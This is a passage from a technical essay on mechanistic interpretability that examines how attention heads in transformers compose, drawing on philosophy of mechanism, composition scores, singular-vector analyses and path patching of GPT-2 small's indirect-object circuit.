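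It fails the others too. Head 1 alone gives B no weight in the output, head 2 alone gives it 0.25, and together they give it 0.98, so we can't recover the joint result by adding their separate effects. Removing head 1 also changes the kind of output, from the token that followed A to a blend of every token in the text. Adding a second copy of head 1 doubles the matching score from 5 to 10 but raises the weight on B only from 0.980 to 0.9999.

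These results depend partly on which property we choose. For a fixed query, the score before softmax is a sum of the earlier heads' contributions to the key. K-composition alone therefore meets the fourth condition for scores and fails it only for attention weights, and the same is true of Q-composition alone. When earlier heads supply both the query and the key, even the scores fail the condition, because doubling both heads' outputs quadruples the term that multiplies them together.

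V-composition is a harder case. The order of the heads matters, even though a V-composed pair can look like an aggregate because its output is linear in the input when the attention patterns are fixed, so doubling the embeddings doubles the output. Let head *p* attend to the previous token, and let head *s* attend to position 3 from every later position. With *p* in the first layer and *s* in the second, the pair at position 5 carries information from position 2, because *s* attends to position 3, where *p* has already brought it. If the heads exchange layers, the pair carries information from position 3 instead. Two previous-token heads are an exception, since exchanging them leaves the two-tokens-back pattern unchanged.

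A V-composed pair also fails the fourth condition, even though it is linear in the input, because its output depends on the product of the two heads' OV matrices. Doubling both matrices quadruples the output, and removing either head eliminates it. We can regroup a longer chain of V-composed heads as long as we keep them in order.

By Wimsatt's conditions, any of the three forms of composition makes a transformer more than an aggregate. But an untrained network with random weights is also more than an aggregate, since exchanging two of its layers changes its output, and nobody would say that such a network has a mechanism for induction. Wimsatt's conditions can show that heads do more than add up, but not that their interaction accounts for any particular behaviour.

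### Space, time and levels

Craver's account, like the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides organization into several kinds. Spatial organization includes the location, shape and orientation of the parts. Temporal organization includes the order, rate and duration of their activities. A mechanism can also be organized hierarchically, with some parts that are themselves mechanisms.

The spatial arrangement of a transformer's parts does not affect its output, since the same calculation can run on differently arranged chips. The position in the text at which a head writes and the subspace of the residual stream it writes to play a role similar to that of spatial arrangement in other mechanisms. A later head must read from that subspace for the two heads to compose, which resembles the fit between a neurotransmitter and its receptor more than the distance between two cells.

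Order has a direct counterpart in a transformer, because a head can read only from earlier layers. Attention adds a second order, since it moves information only forwards through the text. Rate and duration have no counterpart within a single run, because a chip that took twice as long over every layer would produce the same logits. A single run also has no feedback loops, although many biological mechanisms do. A loop appears only when the model generates text and takes its own last token as input.

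For mechanists, according to the Encyclopedia, one thing is at a lower level than another when it is a working part of it, so a transformer's layers are not levels in this sense. The previous-token head and the induction head are in different layers but on the same level, because each is a part of the pair that performs induction, and the pair is one level up. The name "induction head" obscures this because it refers only to the second head, although induction takes both. Composition in the interpretability researchers' sense connects parts on the same level. Of the three forms, V-composition comes closest to creating a new level, because the pair has its own attention pattern and OV matrix and can serve as a part in a longer chain.

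### Which heads belong to the mechanism

A transformer runs all its heads on every text, whether or not they matter to the behaviour being studied. Craver's mutual manipulability test is meant to separate the relevant parts of a system from the rest. Under this test, a part belongs to the mechanism if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes what the part does. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science*, a page in an online framework for judging claims about circuits, applies the test to transformers. In its version, researchers test the first direction by intervening on a component and the second by changing the model's input.

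Head 2 in the induction example passes the test in both directions. Removing it eliminates the prediction of B. Changing the text from A B C A to A B C D leaves the model no repeated pattern to continue, and head 2's attention to B drops from 0.98 to 0.25.

Head 1 is less straightforward. Removing it disrupts the prediction, so it passes in the first direction. But changing the last token from A to D doesn't affect what head 1 writes at B's position, because later tokens can't influence earlier positions. If we instead change the first token, giving the model D B C A, head 1 writes D at B's position, where it previously wrote A. This counts as a change if we describe the head's activity as writing A, but not if we describe it as copying the previous token, which it does on all three texts. Whether the test includes head 1 therefore depends on which texts we compare and how we describe the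 head's activity.

Philosophers have raised a more general objection. Craver took his idea of intervention from Woodward, for whom an ideal intervention changes one variable and affects others only through it. But a mechanism's behaviour consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the behaviour first and the parts only as a result. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer critics of this kind with a new version of the test, matched interlevel experiments, which treats a mechanism as a process that leads from an input to an output. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that this removes the incoherence, but only by reducing the relation between part and whole to causal mediation, in which the part is a step between cause and effect. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) deny that the new version preserves the spirit of the old one.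 Circuit researchers lose little if these critics are right, because they usually want to find the steps between input tokens and logits.

Redundancy causes more trouble in practice. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that interpretability researchers often assume a counterfactual theory of causation, in which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Suppose a model has two copies of head 1. Removing either copy lowers the weight on B only from 0.9999 to 0.980, so neither seems to matter, even though the prediction depends on having at least one. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small raise a similar problem. Mechanistic Validity concludes that whether these heads belong to the IOI circuit depends on whether we define the circuit by how the model operates normally or by how it operates under ablation.

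Both versions of the test identify parts but don't show how the parts connect. Two heads could pass in both directions because each adds directly to the logit for "Mary", even if neither reads the other's output. To detect organization, an experimenter has to change the connection between two heads without changing the heads themselves.

### Changing one connection at a time

In the version quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward's condition requires a model of a mechanism to describe each part's behaviour with a generalization that holds under intervention. It must also be possible to change each generalization without changing the others. Philosophers call this independence "modularity".

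Attention heads meet the condition almost by construction. Four matrices determine what a head does with the vectors it receives, and a programmer can edit one head's matrices without changing any other's. Even the backup heads meet it, although they start copying names when the usual heads are ablated. Ablation changes only the backup heads' inputs, so their matrices and the functions they compute stay the same.

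The conflict returns when we describe heads more coarsely, as researchers usually do. For example, "This head contributes little to copying names" is true of a backup head in the intact model but false after the ablation. A circuit diagram labeled with such generalizations is not modular, even though the underlying network is.

Connections between heads are less independent than the heads themselves. The strength of the K-link in the induction example comes from the product $W^{2}_{QK}W^{1}_{OV}$, which the model doesn't store separately. If we edit head 1 so that it stops writing to the second slot, we also cut it off from every other head that reads that slot. If we edit head 2 so that it stops reading the slot, it also loses whatever other heads write there. By contrast, a surgeon can cut one branch of a nerve fibre and leave the others intact. Experimenters can change a single connection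 between heads by giving head 2 an altered copy of the residual stream and leaving the original for everything else. The intervention that Woodward asks for is therefore possible in software, although no change to either head's weights is guaranteed to reproduce it.

A transformer that isn't modular could still count as a mechanism, since the widely used minimal definition doesn't require modularity. But modularity makes a claim about a connection much easier to test, because the experimenter knows that nothing else has changed.

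### When a wiring diagram explains

Levy and Bechtel argued that leaving out detail about the parts, which mechanists often stress, can be the better strategy for one kind of organization, the pattern of causal connections. Their main example comes from research on small patterns of connection that recur in gene regulatory networks. In one of these, X activates both Y and Z, and Z switches on only when it receives signals from both X and Y. Because Y takes time to build up, Z responds to a lasting signal from X but not to a brief one. The pattern produces this filtering whichever genes occupy the three places.

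Some facts about transformers have explanations of this kind. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must grow with the length of the text to perform induction, while a two-layer transformer need not. Explaining the difference requires only that an earlier head can bring information to a position before a later head attends to it, whatever any particular head has learned. The same kind of explanation applies to the errors in which a one-layer model must raise the probability of "keep … in bay" along with that of "keep … in mind". A model with a second layer can avoid these errors because what a later head does can depend on tokens that earlier heads have brought together.

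To explain a particular prediction, a wiring diagram has to show how each part combines its inputs. The diagram "first-layer head → second-layer head" fits both the K-composed and the Q-composed induction circuits, but it also fits two V-composed previous-token heads, which don't perform induction. In the gene example, the same three arrows filter out brief signals if Z needs signals from both X and Y, but not if either signal is enough. For heads, the labels Q, K and V partly show how the inputs are combined.

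### Parts and organization in the philosophy of interpretability

Several philosophers have applied mechanist ideas to neural networks, though mostly without discussing links between heads. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a network's functional organization as the organized activities of its relevant components. This definition is slightly circular, but they usefully restrict it to the structure that a network acquires in training, excluding the architecture that programmers specify beforehand. On their view, a component can be a single neuron, a circuit or a representation spread over many neurons.

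Kästner and Crook's main case is a set of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back through five layers, which contain about 50,000 parameters. They described how simple edge detectors feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. One of them then built an artificial version by setting its weights by hand to follow this description, and it responded to images much as the trained network did. Kästner and Crook call this reconstruction a severe test, meaning one that the description would probably have failed if it were false.

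Rebuilding is weaker evidence when different organizations produce the same behaviour. One can build an induction circuit by hand with either K-composition or Q-composition, and both versions will complete A B C A with B. Matching a trained model's output with a hand-built circuit therefore doesn't show which version the model uses. The rebuilding in the InceptionV1 case is convincing in large part because researchers had already traced the trained connections.

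Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) takes up two questions that bear on composition, one of which is what counts as a part. Rabiza counts connections as entities of a network, along with neurons, filters, circuits and features. A link between heads would then be one more part, and how it is organized with the other parts would still need describing. Treating a V-composed pair of heads as a virtual head has the same effect.

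The other question is whether neural networks are mechanisms at all. A strict mechanist may require a complete account that includes the physical structure carrying out the computation, but researchers usually describe networks as abstract mathematics. Rabiza replies that such descriptions can serve as "mechanism sketches", which deliberately omit some structural detail. He also accepts that they can show how a system's components relate without revealing the overall algorithm that those relations carry out. So a diagram of composed heads can be correct about every connection and still leave us unsure what the circuit computes.

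Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a higher standard by asking for a causal chain with no unexplained gaps, which covers the relevant components, their organization and their interactions. They also distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's. An arrow between two heads predicts no intermediate values, so it can't be explanatorily faithful on its own. The worked induction example could be, because it specifies the contents of both slots after the first layer, and one could compare these with the values in a real model.

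Williams and colleagues are more permissive, judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, the links between heads could be the right organization for some questions but not others, particularly where heads aren't the most useful parts.

Mechanistic Validity's *A05 — MDC / Glennan New Mechanism* (MDC stands for Machamer, Darden and Craver) gives the most direct statement about transformers. The framework's pages name no author, so its claims have to be judged by their arguments. It defines organization in a transformer circuit by three things: which heads write information that others read, what each head computes from its inputs, and how the stages depend on one another. This is broader than composition, which covers mainly the first. On this account, besides showing that certain heads affect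 IOI, one must show that Name Mover Heads receive information from S-Inhibition Heads, which receive it from heads that detect the repeated name, and that this arrangement produces the answer.

Mechanistic Validity also allows either of the first two items to hold without the other. Two heads may be strongly connected in the weights even though one doesn't perform the operation researchers attribute to it. A head may also perform its operation correctly but be only weakly connected to the next stage. Each case counts against the proposed mechanism in a different way. The framework's formula for connection strength is narrower than its definition, since it multiplies the writing head's output matrix by the reading head's query matrix, which measures Q-composition. The standard induction circuit uses K-composition, and measuring that requires the key matrix.

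Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of IOI, the best-studied circuit, rates the causal evidence as only "Causally suggestive". It finds the strongest evidence for the claims that the heads are necessary and sufficient, and the weakest for the claim that their effect is specific to the task.

### What a link between heads leaves out

Token position is the clearest omission. In the induction example, suppose head 1 attends two tokens back instead of one and copies what it finds in the same way. After A B C A, the second slot at position 3 now holds A, so head 2 attends to position 3 and predicts C instead of B. The product $W^{2}_{QK}W^{1}_{OV}$ is unchanged, so any measure based on it gives the same composition strength. The prediction changes because head 1's QK circuit makes it attend to a different position. A full description must include the positions the earlier head reads from and writes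 to, as well as which later head reads the result.

The algebra of links between heads also leaves out routes that pass through an MLP layer. We could call these routes composition too, because one component still reads what another wrote, but no fixed matrix describes the whole route. The omission matters for IOI, where Wang and colleagues found that knocking out the first MLP layer destroys GPT-2 small's performance, although knocking out any single later one has little effect.

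All these components share the residual stream, so other components can interfere with a connection between two heads. Suppose a third head writes the exact opposite of head 1's output into the second slot. The two contributions cancel, head 2 has nothing to match, and the prediction of B fails, even though the weights of heads 1 and 2 and the strength of the link between them are unchanged. Whether a signal arrives depends on what the other components have written to the same part of the stream.

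Finally, a connection can exist in the weights without contributing to the behaviour on a given text, as when the induction pair receives A B C D. Neuroscientists similarly distinguish an anatomical connection from the activity that passes along it. This distinction is central for mechanists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes mechanisms that involve machines as "machines in action rather than merely a static and inert arrangement of parts". By that standard, a table of connection strengths describes something that could take part in a mechanism, but finding out whether it does requires running the model.

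### Trivial, sufficient or incomplete?

A sceptic can argue that composition is trivial because every layered function passes the output of one step to the next, so "the heads compose" may mean little more than "the network has layers". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists among the field's working assumptions that successive layers transform and combine features in structured circuits, but a sceptic could say that the layers of almost any deep network transform and combine features. Critics have similarly complained that the concept of mechanism has become too broad to exclude anything. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists things that are not mechanisms, including relations of mathematical necessity. The expansion of a transformer into paths is such a relation, and it holds for untrained networks as well as trained ones.

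The sceptic is right about the algebra, but claims about trained models concern particular links, which training might not have produced. GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible links between heads, and the claim that an inhibition signal reaches the queries of the Name Mover Heads could have been false. Kästner and Crook's distinction between architecture and learned structure supports this reply, although they drew it for neural networks in general. However, if the architecture makes composition possible without any training, then "these heads compose" explains very little until someone specifies which links are strong, what passes through them and when.

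At the other extreme, one could hold that composition is the organization, and there is a good case for this. If we keep both heads in the induction circuit but cut the connection between them, each can still do what it did before on the inputs it receives, but the prediction fails. The same thing happens when we move two nerve cells apart. A link from one head to another also seems to play the same role as an arrow in Machamer and colleagues' chains.

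The example with the two-tokens-back head counts against this view, because the link stays the same while the prediction changes. In the opposite case, K-composition and Q-composition provide different links for the same prediction. So neither the links nor the behaviour alone determines the other. A defender could widen "composition" to include attention patterns, token positions, MLP layers and the content of each signal. That would make the claim much more plausible, but it would no longer be about which heads read what others write.

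The remaining view, that composition is necessary but incomplete, is closest to Mechanistic Validity's three-part definition. But composition isn't necessary for every behaviour. A one-layer model can learn that "keep … in" often leads to "mind", even though no head in it reads another's output. Composition can be necessary only for behaviours in which one head needs information from another, and which behaviours those are depends partly on how the model receives its input. For example, induction would need only one head if each token's initial vector already contained the previous token. Whether composition is the organization of a transformer therefore has to be assessed separately for each behaviour in each model.

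The other objection is that it is too easy to call an explanation "incomplete", since every explanation omits something. By Craver's own standard, as Baumgartner and Casini quote him, a good explanation describes "all and only" the components and organizational features relevant to the phenomenon, so a critic can't demand irrelevant ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise denies that mechanists must include every detail or that more detail always makes an explanation better. An account of induction can therefore leave out any MLP layer that makes no difference to it, but an account of IOI in GPT-2 small must include the MLP layers the task depends on.

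To describe a link between heads, we need to know which head writes and which reads, whether the signal enters the queries, keys or values, at which token positions, what information passes, and on which texts the model uses the link. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would also want the activations an explanation predicts to match the model's at every layer, though they accept that the precision required depends on the explanation's purpose. Explaining why two layers suffice for induction takes much less precision than guaranteeing how a model will behave on a new text.

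## Weight measurements: which heads are connected

Researchers can work out part of this description without running the model. A trained head's fixed weight matrices determine which directions in the residual stream it can read from and write to. Researchers can compare the matrices of two heads to estimate how strongly the later head would respond to the earlier one's output, and whether that output would enter the later head's queries, keys or values.

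### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues make this comparison with a number called the composition score. They multiply the two heads' matrices together, then divide the size of the product by the sizes of the two factors. Size here means the Frobenius norm, $\|M\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For an earlier head $a$ and a later head $b$, the three forms are

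$$C_Q = \frac{\|(W^b_{QK})^{\top} W^a_{OV}\|_F}{\|W^b_{QK}\|_F\,\|W^a_{OV}\|_F}, \qquad
C_K = \frac{\|W^b_{QK} W^a_{OV}\|_F}{\|W^b_{QK}\|_F\,\|W^a_{OV}\|_F}, \qquad
C_V = \frac{\|W^b_{OV} W^a_{OV}\|_F}{\|W^b_{OV}\|_F\,\|W^a_{OV}\|_F}.$$

The Q form needs a transpose because $W_{QK}$ takes the query on its left and the key on its right. All three scores lie between 0 and 1, and doubling either head's matrix doesn't change them.

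We can calculate by hand the composition scores for the two heads that complete A B C A. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A to D, so each slot holds four numbers and the stream has eight dimensions. Head 1's OV matrix copies the first slot into the second. It has four entries of 1, so its norm is 2. Head 2's QK matrix compares the first slot at one position with the second slot at another. It has four entries of 5, so its norm is 10. Their product for K-composition also has four entries of 5 and a norm of 10, which gives a score of 10 / (10 × 2) = 0.5. The Q and V scores are both 0, because head 2 takes its queries and values from the first slot, where head 1 writes nothing.

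A score of 0.5 seems low for this connection, since head 2's keys contain everything that head 1 writes and nothing else. A formula from Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, explains it. (This is not the Wang who studied the IOI circuit.) The square of the score is a weighted average,

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the later head's squared weight on its $k$-th reading direction, $q_\ell$ is the share of the earlier head's on its $\ell$-th writing direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two. In the example, every share is 1/4. Each direction that head 1 writes coincides with one direction that head 2 reads and is perpendicular to the other three, so four pairs contribute 1/16 each, and $C^2$ is 1/4.

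A perfect connection spread evenly over $r$ dimensions scores $1/\sqrt{r}$. This is 1 for a single dimension and 0.125 for 64. A low score can therefore mean either that two heads use different parts of the stream or that they share a large part of it evenly.

To interpret a score, we also need to know what unrelated heads would score. Elhage and colleagues estimated the average for random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it. Wang derives a chance level exactly. If we rotate one head's directions at random, the average of $C^2$ is $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the stream, however the two heads distribute their weight. In the eight-dimensional example this is 0.125, so the K-link's 0.25 is only twice chance. In a large model, a much smaller score can be a strong result. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so chance is about 0.0013, and two heads that matched perfectly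 across 64 dimensions would have a $C^2$ of 0.0156, or 12 times chance.

### The two-layer model of 2021

Elhage and colleagues applied the score to a trained model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. They found K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, but no significant Q- or V-composition. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back. The second-layer heads were induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The heads did this even on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where they could not have relied on common phrases.

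The composition score doesn't show what passes along a connection. If head 2's four entries were −5 instead of 5, the K score would still be 0.5, but head 2 would attend away from the match, giving B a weight of only 0.002. Elhage and colleagues therefore also looked at eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor the matrix multiplies it by. If a matrix from tokens to logits has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises its own logits, which copying requires. Similarly, positive eigenvalues in the matrix between queries and shifted keys indicate that tokens match themselves. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones.

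For every induction head in the model, both matrices had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues had picked these heads for their strong K-composition and then tested the same K-composition term, but they argue that the test is still informative because a large product need not have positive eigenvalues, as the −5 example shows. They also caution that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

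In the runs with fixed attention patterns, the many virtual heads with low V scores contributed little in this model, even together. The direct contributions of individual heads mattered more, especially in the second layer. These runs don't measure how much Q- and K-composition matter, because the fixed patterns already include their effects.

### The correction

The figure of composition scores turned out to be wrong. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, explains in a published correction that the group had written a software library to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices, and that the library had a bug. For some quantities, one can move a matrix from the end of a product to the front without changing the result. For example, $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The library used this shortcut for the Frobenius norm too, where it fails. With

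$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

the product $AB$ is zero, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has a norm of 1.

For K-composition, the numerator should have been

$$\|W_Q^{b\top} W_K^{b}\, W_O^{a} W_V^{a}\|_F ,$$

but the code computed one of

$$\|W_K^{b}\, W_O^{a} W_V^{a}\, W_Q^{b\top}\|_F \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|W_V^{a}\, W_Q^{b\top} W_K^{b}\, W_O^{a}\|_F .$$

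Both wrong versions multiply $W_V^a$ by $W_Q^{b\top}$, so they are large only if the earlier head takes its values from directions that the later head also uses for its queries. Induction meets this extra condition, because the previous-token head carries a token's identity and the induction head's query is also a token's identity. In effect, the code detected induction and missed most other composition. In the A B C A example, both identities come from the first slot, and the faulty numerator is 10, the same as the correct one. If head 1 copied its information from a third slot instead, the correct numerator would still be 10, but the faulty one would be 0.

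In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is also more composition between other heads. Mainly, two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah notes that this fits the paper's remark that induction heads can be more complicated than the minimal version. The bug affected no other figure, so the eigenvalue and ablation results stand. But the most striking claim in the original analysis was that one previous-token head feeds a set of induction heads, and the model's organization is less simple than that.

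### Channels of one or two dimensions

In GPT-2 small, which has MLP layers and many more heads, the score was much less informative. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested the score on pairs of heads that interact in the IOI task, according to experiments by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the heads communicate through only a few dimensions, and that a score for whole matrices mixes this signal with everything else the heads do.

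To separate the signal, they used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} .$$

With vectors as columns, each component reads one direction, $v_i$, and writes one direction, $u_i$, with its singular value, $s_i$, as the strength. A head's OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 components, and Merullo and colleagues computed a composition score for each.

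In the IOI circuit, S-Inhibition Heads affect the queries of Name Mover Head 9.9, which is head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero. One of the 64 components of S-Inhibition Head 8.6 had a score with 9.9 five standard deviations above the average. The other S-Inhibition Heads also had a dominant component. Two components stood out in the V-composition from head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, to the S-Inhibition Heads.

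They found no such outlier for K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. The A B C A example suggests a reason. Head 1's OV matrix has four components, one for each token, and each scores 0.5 with head 2, so none stands out even though the two heads are perfectly connected. An induction head has to match any token in the vocabulary, which presumably takes many dimensions, whereas "avoid the first name" and "avoid the second name" can be opposite ends of a single dimension.

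Merullo and colleagues then deleted components from the weights and measured the effect on inhibition, defined as head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring component of one S-Inhibition Head generally reduced inhibition by 7–14%, although deleting it in head 7.3 had little effect. Average inhibition fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept only the highest-scoring component in each of these heads, and to 0.04 when they kept only the component with the largest singular value. So the direction in which a head can write most strongly may contribute almost nothing to a particular connection, which helps explain why scores for whole matrices were so noisy.

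Starting from one component of head 7.9, they could also recover much of the IOI circuit from scores alone, but they needed the earlier experiments to choose that starting point.

Other researchers use singular vectors to describe individual heads. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) converts the singular vectors of a head's OV matrix into tokens to find out what the head encodes. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats singular vectors as gates. In this account, a head passes information between two tokens when they jointly activate a pair of singular vectors in its QK matrix and one in its OV matrix, all with large singular values. The head's weights define these gates, which open or stay closed depending on the tokens.

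### Scoring every pair

Merullo and colleagues started from a known circuit, but other studies score all the pairs of heads in a model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) ranks pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by how much their subspaces overlap. According to Wang, this method discards the singular values, so it treats a direction that a head barely uses the same as one it uses heavily. Wang's map keeps the singular values and covers every possible link between heads in seven models, as well as links to and from individual MLP neurons. For the smallest GPT-2 model and the largest model on the map, the table gives the share of links between heads whose $C^2$ is at least two standard deviations above or below chance.

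| Form | GPT-2 small: above / below | Pythia-6.9B: above / below |
|---|---|---|
| K | 55% / 34% | 84% / 4% |
| Q | 61% / 27% | 50% / 10% |
| V | 25% / 65% | 31% / 50% |

In untrained models, only 2–3% of links lie that far from chance on either side, so training must produce the rest. The low V scores are consistent with the minor role of virtual heads in the 2021 model, but Wang does not settle why training lowers the scores of so many pairs.

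Beating chance is a weak criterion because nearly half of all links do so. Wang therefore also compared each link with others of the same form and the same distance between layers, and kept only the exceptional ones, which left 1,051 of the 28,512 possible links in GPT-2 small. Previous-token head 4.11 had the highest K score of any earlier head for all five induction heads. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component in this kind of connection. The two results are compatible because a connection spread over many dimensions can raise the score of the whole matrix without making any one component score much higher than the others.

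Wang then sorted the heads into groups according to these links and tested the group of 30 that contained all five induction heads. Wang measured how much the model's prediction error falls when a block of 128 random tokens repeats. Replacing the contributions of all 30 heads with averages removed 94.7% of this improvement, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size from the same layers. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. This is good evidence that the scores can locate heads that matter for induction, but weaker evidence about how those heads are organized, because the ablation removed whole heads and would have had the same effect whether or not the heads used the links between them.

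### A key-side score for larger models

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *HOW LLMs Are Persuaded*, adapted the composition score to study why models give up correct answers. They tested four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a passage arguing for a wrong option. In each model they identified one or two "decision heads" in the middle layers, which copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama-3 8B, they took examples where the passage had changed the answer and replaced the decision head's attention pattern with the one from a run without the passage. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average, and replacing the head's entire output in the same way raised it by 47. The passage therefore acts largely by changing where the head attends, so the researchers looked for earlier heads that could influence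 the decision head's keys.

They first approximated the decision head's QK matrix by one query direction and one key direction, $u_k$. Under this approximation, the option whose vector extends furthest along $u_k$ gets the most attention. An earlier head can influence the choice by writing along $u_k$, but other layers may alter what it wrote before the decision head reads it. Sun and colleagues estimated the average effect of everything in between as a matrix $A$, using derivatives at 7,813 token positions in ordinary text. With $B = A\,W_{OV}$, their score is

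$$C_{\text{key}} = \frac{\|u_k^{\top} B\|_2}{\|B\|_F} .$$

Its square is the fraction of the earlier head's squared weight, after the intervening layers, that lies along $u_k$.

For all five decision heads, scores were generally higher several layers before the decision head than in the layers just before it. When Sun and colleagues replaced the outputs of earlier attention layers in a running model, the largest effects came from broadly the same layers as the higher scores. They treat the replacements as evidence of causation and the scores only as evidence of alignment. The two methods also agree only on regions of layers, so their agreement doesn't confirm individual links.

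This version handles intervening layers better than the original score, but it no longer depends on the weights alone, because $u_k$ is fitted to attention scores on actual prompts and $A$ is averaged over actual text. $A$ also includes only routes that stay at one token position, so it misses any route on which another head first moves the signal to a different position.

### From a connection to its use

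Layer normalization complicates all these scores because its scale changes with the text. A composition score is a ratio that doesn't include this scale, so it can't show how large the signal will be when the later head reads it. Elhage and colleagues add that the changing scale makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

Rotary position encoding, which many newer models use, is a more serious problem for Q- and K-composition. It rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the attention score becomes $x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{i-j} W_K\, x_j$, with a different matrix $R_{i-j}$ for each distance between tokens. A head then has no single QK matrix. Merullo and colleagues conclude that they can't calculate Q and K scores properly for such models. In Pythia-160m, which uses rotary encoding, they first found the link from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover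 Head by path patching, an intervention on a running model. Wang's map includes Q and K scores for the Pythia models, but it uses the product without the rotation, which is exact only when a token attends to itself. Sun and colleagues also leave the rotation out of their approximation, but checked that removing it from the model largely preserves the decision heads' attention.

Composition scores also miss cancellation by other components. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons in trained models erase information from the residual stream by reading it and writing its negative.

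Even if none of this interferes, a model may not use a connection for the task at hand. Wang describes the map as one of "potential connectivity, not traffic". Merullo and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for other components that compose strongly with Name Mover Head 9.9 and found four heads that earlier work had not connected with copying. Head 8.3 had the strongest link, yet deleting its relevant component reduced inhibition on IOI sentences by less than 0.01. On other texts, 8.3 tends to attend to words that could come next. For example, it attends strongly from "eating" to an earlier "pork", but not from "drinking". It may direct 9.9 towards such words, but when the researchers added its signal to the stream, the effect on 9.9 varied from text to text. The link in the weights is the same for every text, so researchers have to change the connection while the model runs to find out whether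 9.9 relies on it for a given sentence.

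## Interventions: which connections a trained model uses

Ablating a head removes all its effects at once. If the model's answer changes, we still don't know which later heads depended on the missing output, or whether it reached them through their queries, keys or values. To test a single connection, an experimenter has to change only what one head receives from another. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced a method for this, path patching, and used it to trace GPT-2 small's answers on IOI sentences backwards from the output.

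### Path patching

The method uses two texts. The first is the text for which we want to explain the model's answer, and the second is similar but lacks the information the task requires. The method also needs a sender, which is a head, and a receiver, which is either the queries, keys or values of one or more later heads, or the final residual stream. The experimenter runs the model four times.

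1. Run it on the second text and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the first text and save every head's output.
3. Run it on the first text again, but give the sender its output from the second text and hold every other head at its saved output. Save what the receiver computes from this altered stream.
4. Run it on the first text once more and insert only the receiver's saved values. Everything after the receiver runs as usual.

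In the third run, holding the other heads fixed stops the sender's altered output from reaching the receiver through another head. In the fourth run, the sender works normally again, so any change in the answer must have come through the receiver.

The two-head model completes A B C A with B. We use D B C A as the second text, where head 1, the sender, writes D at B's position. If we patch that output into head 2's keys, no key matches the query A, and head 2's attention to B falls from 0.98 to 0.25. If we patch it into head 2's queries or values instead, head 2 still attends to B and copies it, because it forms both queries and values from the first slot. Ablating head 1 would also lower the attention to 0.25, but it wouldn't show that the keys were responsible.

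For the second text, Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names. They measured the effect on the logit difference, the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the repeated one. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56, and the model gives the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

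### From the answer back to the names

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model produces its answer at the final "to". Wang and colleagues first looked for heads whose output affects the logits there without passing through another head. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These are the Name Mover Heads, whose attention to the correct name averages 0.59.

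The Name Mover Heads' OV circuits copy names in general. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by a Name Mover's OV matrix and the unembedding. The same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference instead. These Negative Name Mover Heads attend to names and lower those names' logits. The researchers speculate that this makes the model less confident and so reduces its loss when it makes mistakes.

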